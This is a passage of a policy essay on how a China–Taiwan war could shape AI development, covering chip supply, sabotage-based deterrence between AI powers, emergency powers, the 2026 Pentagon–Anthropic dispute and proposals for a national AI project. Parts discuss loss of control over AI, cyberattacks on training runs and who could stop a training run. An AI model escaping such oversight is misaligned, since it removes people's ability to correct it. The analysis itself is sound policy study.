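Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see the AI race as an added reason for Beijing to use force, and they don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Each new chip plant in Arizona would make a supply cut-off less damaging, so a Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI would do better to act early.

They stress that politics would still matter most to Beijing, and give reasons for it to wait. China's economy is fragile, its armed forces have had corruption scandals and have little combat experience, and its leaders may think talk of human-level AI is mostly hype.

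The Council on Foreign Relations article stresses that Beijing's claim to Taiwan is old, and argues that the AI race has raised the island's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. Pham and Scholten add that captured fabs would be of little use without their foreign suppliers.

These are good arguments against the idea that China would invade to get TSMC's fabs. They are much weaker against the motive that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe, because China could stop chips from reaching America without running any fabs. Pham and Scholten also cite the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. By that theory, the November rule made TSMC less of a reason for Beijing to keep the peace.

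However, a blockade would be a slow way to stop American AI. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was a year away from superintelligence, cutting off new chips would still leave American companies with tens of millions of H100-equivalents to build it. Blockading Taiwan to slow American AI makes more sense if they expect the race to last well into the 2030s, but then they would have less reason to hurry. AI is therefore more likely to influence the timing of a war that Beijing wanted for other reasons than to cause one by itself.

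### Threatening the AI projects themselves

A government that feared a breakthrough within months would have more reason to attack the project directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this threat could keep the peace through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If a rival were about to gain sole control of superintelligence, a state would fear for its survival, because the rival could use the AI as a weapon or lose control of it. The state would therefore try to sabotage the project first. It could start with spying and escalate to secret cyberattacks on training runs, open cyberattacks on power plants or data centres, and finally bombing. If both governments know this, neither should risk trying to gain sole control.

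They compare this to nuclear deterrence and think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. To keep that relationship stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and to build data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in some ways. A missile launch is obvious, but a company's AI could start improving itself without any change visible by satellite. The rival might attack on a false alarm or notice too late. A copy of the model stored elsewhere could also survive an attack on the data centre that trained it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over the other's computing, so the threat to bomb may not be believable either.

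Losing Taiwan's chips would also change deterrence. The American advantage would lie mostly in data centres whose chips nobody could replace, while China would still be adding chips of its own. If sabotage destroyed half of each country's pre-war chips in the last row of the table, the United States would have about 1.1 times as much compute as China after four years, instead of 1.9 times. The United States would have more to lose from an exchange of attacks on data centres, and China might find it more useful to threaten such attacks.

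### Taiwan's chips as a bargaining counter

A crisis could also end in a deal that gives China better chips. Sosis suggests that Beijing might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to let chip exports resume in return for concessions. The United States might loosen its export controls or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. A president who didn't think AI would decide the balance of power might see this as a small concession that would end the crisis and open a market for American companies.

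Such a trade is plausible because Washington has already treated chips as negotiable. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes how controls meant to preserve an American advantage become bargaining tools. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will probably keep the United States from fully enforcing its controls even in peacetime.

Rhodium Group's peacetime scenarios give a rough idea of what the United States might lose in a deal. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the second, it closes the remaining gaps in its controls.

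| Policy | American compute in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent through American clouds | 7 times China's | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

A bargain that traded away the export controls could therefore shrink the American lead about as much as several years without Taiwan's chips, even if Taiwan's fabs stayed intact. The effect would depend on what China received. Renting chips would help Chinese developers at once, but Washington could end the arrangement later. EUV machines would take years to turn into chips, but China would keep the machines and the experience if relations broke down again. Huawei would benefit soonest from access to Korean HBM, because memory limits its production.

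The bargain would also restore chip supplies to American companies, ending most of the delay in AI progress that a blockade had caused. People who hope a Taiwan crisis would allow more time for safety work could instead get a short interruption followed by a closer race.

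## Whether war would move AI into emergency state programs

A government could also respond to a chip shortage by rationing the remaining chips at home. If it then used wartime powers to direct, fund or take over AI development, that would be an emergency state program. Sosis fears that such programs would be secret and leave little room for safety research. But a single guarded project might be harder to steal from and easier to stop than several competing companies.

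### From rationing to a single project

After a chip cut-off, arms makers, carmakers, hospitals and AI companies would compete for the few chips fabs could still supply. The government would probably start rationing them, and buyers might welcome this, as the companies in RAND's exercise did.

Military orders would come first. In June 2026, for example, after the smaller war with Iran had run down American missile stocks, Trump used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

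The armed forces would also want computing time, mostly to run existing models that sift intelligence or look for weaknesses in enemy software. A government that saw AI only as a tool for the current war might therefore take chips from training, which would slow frontier AI more than the shortage alone. A government would advance frontier AI only if its leaders came to believe that a much stronger model could decide the war.

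If they did believe that, they would have a strong reason to concentrate the chips. Five developers sharing a stock that no longer grew could not make their training runs much bigger for long, but one project with all the chips could. Officials would also find one project easier to supply and supervise. Because its models would count as military secrets, outside testers would need security clearances to examine them and permission to publish anything.

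A government could stop after any of these steps. Rationing wafers doesn't require merging AI companies, and a merged project could still let outsiders test its models. How far the United States or China would go depends partly on what their laws allow.

### American emergency powers

| Tool | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priorities | Officials can make a company fill defence orders before its other orders | Designed for things the company already sells |
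| Defense Production Act, allocations | The president can direct where scarce materials, services and facilities go | To control a civilian market, the president must find that the item is scarce and essential to defence |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | The government can lend, subsidise and promise to buy, so that companies expand production | New fabs take years |
| Supply-chain designation | The Pentagon can keep a company's products out of sensitive systems | Courts disagree about how far it goes |
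| Classification | Officials can make information secret if the government owns, produces or controls it | Doesn't normally cover research a company pays for itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block dealings with foreign countries, companies and people | Little power over purely domestic business |

The priorities and allocations powers are both in Title I of the Act, one of three titles that still hold real authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Congress let the Act's other four titles expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him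 return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to nationalise OpenAI would therefore probably need a new law.

Title I of the Defense Production Act could achieve much of the same result without an emergency state program. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, and a Pentagon priority order for computing time would come ahead of their contracts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The Act also protects a company from damages if it breaks a contract to comply with such an order. So the contracts that would otherwise protect these developers for a while in a shortage might protect them very little in a war.

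Nobody has used Title I of the Defense Production Act to stop an AI training run. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Trump believes the Act and existing security laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI, while experts warn that these tools are untested on frontier models. Lawmakers wrote the Act to increase production, so to stop a training run, officials would have to allocate the chips to another use. In 2023, the Biden administration used a different part of the Act to order developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

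The Act also keeps coming close to expiry. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension to 30 September 2026. By mid-September, Phillips gave the expiry date as December. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably place new orders under some existing ones. Congress would surely renew the Act quickly if a war began, but it might change the terms. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add conditions that a president must meet before invoking Title I. Critics want tighter limits, and Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general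 tool for subsidising favoured industries.

If chip supplies were cut off, the government would probably have to allocate the remaining chips as well as set priorities among orders. In the Second World War, the United States at first gave military orders priority ratings, and factories filled the highest-rated orders first. Officials soon gave out so many top ratings that there was not enough metal to fill the top-rated orders. In 1943 the War Production Board, which ran the war economy, switched to the Controlled Materials Plan. It divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminium among the army, the navy and other agencies, and each divided its share among its own contractors.

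Wafers would be easier to ration than steel because so few fabs make them. But the War Production Board divided metal among thousands of factories, while a modern allocator would divide wafers among about five AI companies. Each decision would matter far more to the company concerned, and officials would be more tempted to favour companies for personal or political reasons.

### Chinese mobilisation law

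Beijing has fewer legal obstacles. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the Standing Committee of the national legislature can order a full or partial mobilisation if it judges that the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. Because Beijing claims Taiwan, a war over the island would meet that condition almost by definition. The state can then requisition civilian property, with compensation, and take special control of industries including telecommunications, energy and transport. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked, in peace or war.

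These laws fit into a policy called military–civil fusion, which Xi made a national strategy in the mid-2010s. It aims to let the armed forces use technology from private companies and universities, and vice versa. Officials use the phrase less now, but the aim has not changed. Chinese regulators already influence where companies get their chips, and have discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, for example.

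China could therefore set up a single project after a shortage faster than the United States could, but it is less clear that it would gain much. Chinese developers use a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, and training one model across both is awkward, so the pooled chips would provide less usable computing power than their combined total. Merging companies would also end the competition among DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others that has helped Chinese models stay within months of American ones. And if Chinese leaders still thought that talk of human-level AI was hype, they would probably use their scarce chips for weapons.

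### What the Pentagon tried with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence of how hard an American government will press an AI developer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

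On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to. These threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Some senators called the government's position "incoherent", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

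Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Rules made under the Act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms.

Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In a chip shortage, this would be the government's strongest leverage over the company. Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic would have had to find other providers, and in wartime there would be no spare chips to rent. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that Congress had given Hegseth much narrower powers, over a limited set of purchases.

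The formal designations, which followed in March, were narrower. One, under a military purchasing law, keeps Anthropic's products out of national security systems. The other is under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also lets the government stop its contractors from using a risky product. Anthropic had to sue in two places because challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW's Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), the government had previously given such a label only to companies from rival countries, such as Huawei.

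| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic at an early stage |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Judges refuse to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin strikes down the designation under the purchasing law, and the wider bans |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Judges uphold the designation under the 2018 Act, 2–1 |
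| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had dropped the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

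The majority in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. It considered it reasonable to fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and it rejected the retaliation claim. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, similarly argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

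The two designations are not both settled. By mid-November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

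The war with Iran had already affected the courts. In April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation. They weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A war with China would be far larger, so an AI company that objected to an order should expect even less help from a court in the first months, when most of the chips would change hands.

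The dispute is weaker evidence about a state takeover. The Pentagon wanted to use a finished model freely, and it did not try to direct Anthropic's research, take its chips or merge it with a competitor. It also had other suppliers, but officials kept trying to work with the company they had just banned. A senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and by April other agencies were preparing to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. If a government valued a model this much and could not get one elsewhere, it would have more reason to compel the company than to exclude it.

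### Calls for a national project

The best-known proposal for a state AI programme came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in November 2024 and had nothing to do with a chip shortage. The commission urged Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX" rating, the highest under the Defense Production Act, so that suppliers would fill their orders first.

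Frontier AI has stayed in private hands since then. The government has come closest to changing that with the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The program uses AI and the government's laboratories and data to speed up scientific research, but it does not put the government in charge of frontier models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more relevant to a Taiwan war because it recommended agreements with cloud companies that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

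Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed the commission's idea in 2025, arguing that an open American race for superintelligence would invite Chinese sabotage, the threat on which their theory of deterrence depends.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) analyses a "US National Project" scenario, in which the government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development and tries to stop other countries from advancing. It compares this with three other futures: private development with little regulation, as now; rival countries holding each other back by threatening sabotage; and an internationally agreed halt.

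| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse, such as by terrorists | War between great powers | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments stop it, and they unsurprisingly rate the danger of losing control of AI as high under a national project. They also rate it as high today. On their view, moving AI into a state programme would make misuse less likely and war more likely, but would leave the main danger, loss of control, about the same.

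They list seven ways a national project could fail. In one, the project needs more compute than the United States owns. That seemed unlikely when they wrote, but it would be an early worry for a project started in response to a chip cut-off. In another, alignment turns out to be easy, but the project still fails at it because the work is rushed.

A wartime state AI project would mainly change who controls the chips, since it could hardly add much to AI spending. According to Barnett and Scher, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.5% of American output in their peak years. American companies were already spending several times that share on AI in 2026.

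The Manhattan Project shows how well a single project can do despite wartime shortages. In September 1942 its new head, General Leslie Groves, got permission to use the top emergency priority rating for materials the project could not get otherwise. Copper was scarce, so the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the Treasury to wind the huge magnets in its uranium plant. It tested a bomb less than three years after Groves took over.

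The Manhattan Project also shows how a crash programme can continue after the reason for starting it has gone. The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 on learning that the Germans had abandoned their bomb effort, and almost none of his colleagues followed. Secrecy was so tight that Harry Truman, while vice-president, did not know what the project was for and learned only after he became president.

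### The case against a wartime programme

An AI programme under the same secrecy would get much less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's work for the Pentagon is a small example. The company can't see what the military asks Claude or shut the model down once it is deployed. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before use, but nobody outside learns the results. METR could publish its assessment of Anthropic, but it might not get access to a wartime project.

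The war would also set the program's deadlines. A president who believed China was months from a breakthrough would be unlikely to set aside a year for safety research alone, as Gan's careful plan does. The risk would be highest if both sides had started crash programs and neither knew how far the other had got.

Power would end up with very few people. While chips are plentiful, a company that loses the government's favour can carry on, as Anthropic did in 2026. It told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but it could still rent computing power. Under rationing, it would depend on the officials who had penalised it. Barnett and Scher list an authoritarian seizure of power through AI among the ways a national project could fail. That danger exists even if nobody plans a coup, because courts and legislators would struggle to check a few officials who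 had the only copy of a very capable model and legal authority to keep it secret.

### The case for one

AI companies currently set a low standard for caution. They compete for customers and investors, and none has promised to wait more than two weeks before using a new model for AI research. A single American project would end the race between American companies, but not the race with China.

A state program could also stop serving customers, as Gan's careful company does. A private developer that did this would go bankrupt, but a government could fund the program without revenue, as it would already be doing for much else in a war.

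Security might improve too, because guarded sites and vetted staff would make it harder for another government to steal a model. But a project in a few known places would be easier to sabotage than work spread among five companies. Companies can also get some of this protection without a takeover. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, before its dispute with the Pentagon.

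Barnett and Scher also concede that if the government had already gathered frontier AI into one project, it would have fewer developers to coordinate when it wanted to slow down or stop. They would like any national project to become one that prepares a worldwide halt.

A state programme that could stop its work might still choose not to. The leaders of a wartime programme would have been chosen to win, and they would hear about dangers mainly from staff whose careers depended on its success. A programme that began before the fighting, with a civilian head and outside advisers, could more easily resist the pressure to continue than one a president set up in the first weeks of a blockade. The advantages of a state programme therefore depend on preparation, which a sudden emergency would not allow.

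### How anyone could tell

Supporters and critics of a state programme could agree in advance on what would count as more careful than the companies are now.

| What to compare | Companies in 2026 | A more careful programme |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, and Anthropic redacted part of the findings | Testers with clearances get the same access, and report to Congress as well as to the programme |
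| Waiting time before a new model does AI research | 14 days at Anthropic, as an experiment | Longer, and the programme keeps to it when the war goes badly |
| Compute for safety research | Companies don't publish it; Gan assumes 5% | At least 25%, the minimum in the AI Futures Project's example |
| Who can stop a training run | The company's own leaders | Also someone who does not answer to the head of the programme |

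Most of this would be secret during a war, so the public would have to judge from indirect signs. One would be the text of the law or order creating the programme, which would show whether Congress had a role and whether the emergency powers had an end date. Another would be what happened to the companies' safety teams. It would be mildly reassuring if their members joined the programme and stayed, but if they started to resign, as Rotblat did, outsiders would have reason to worry even if those leaving couldn't say why.
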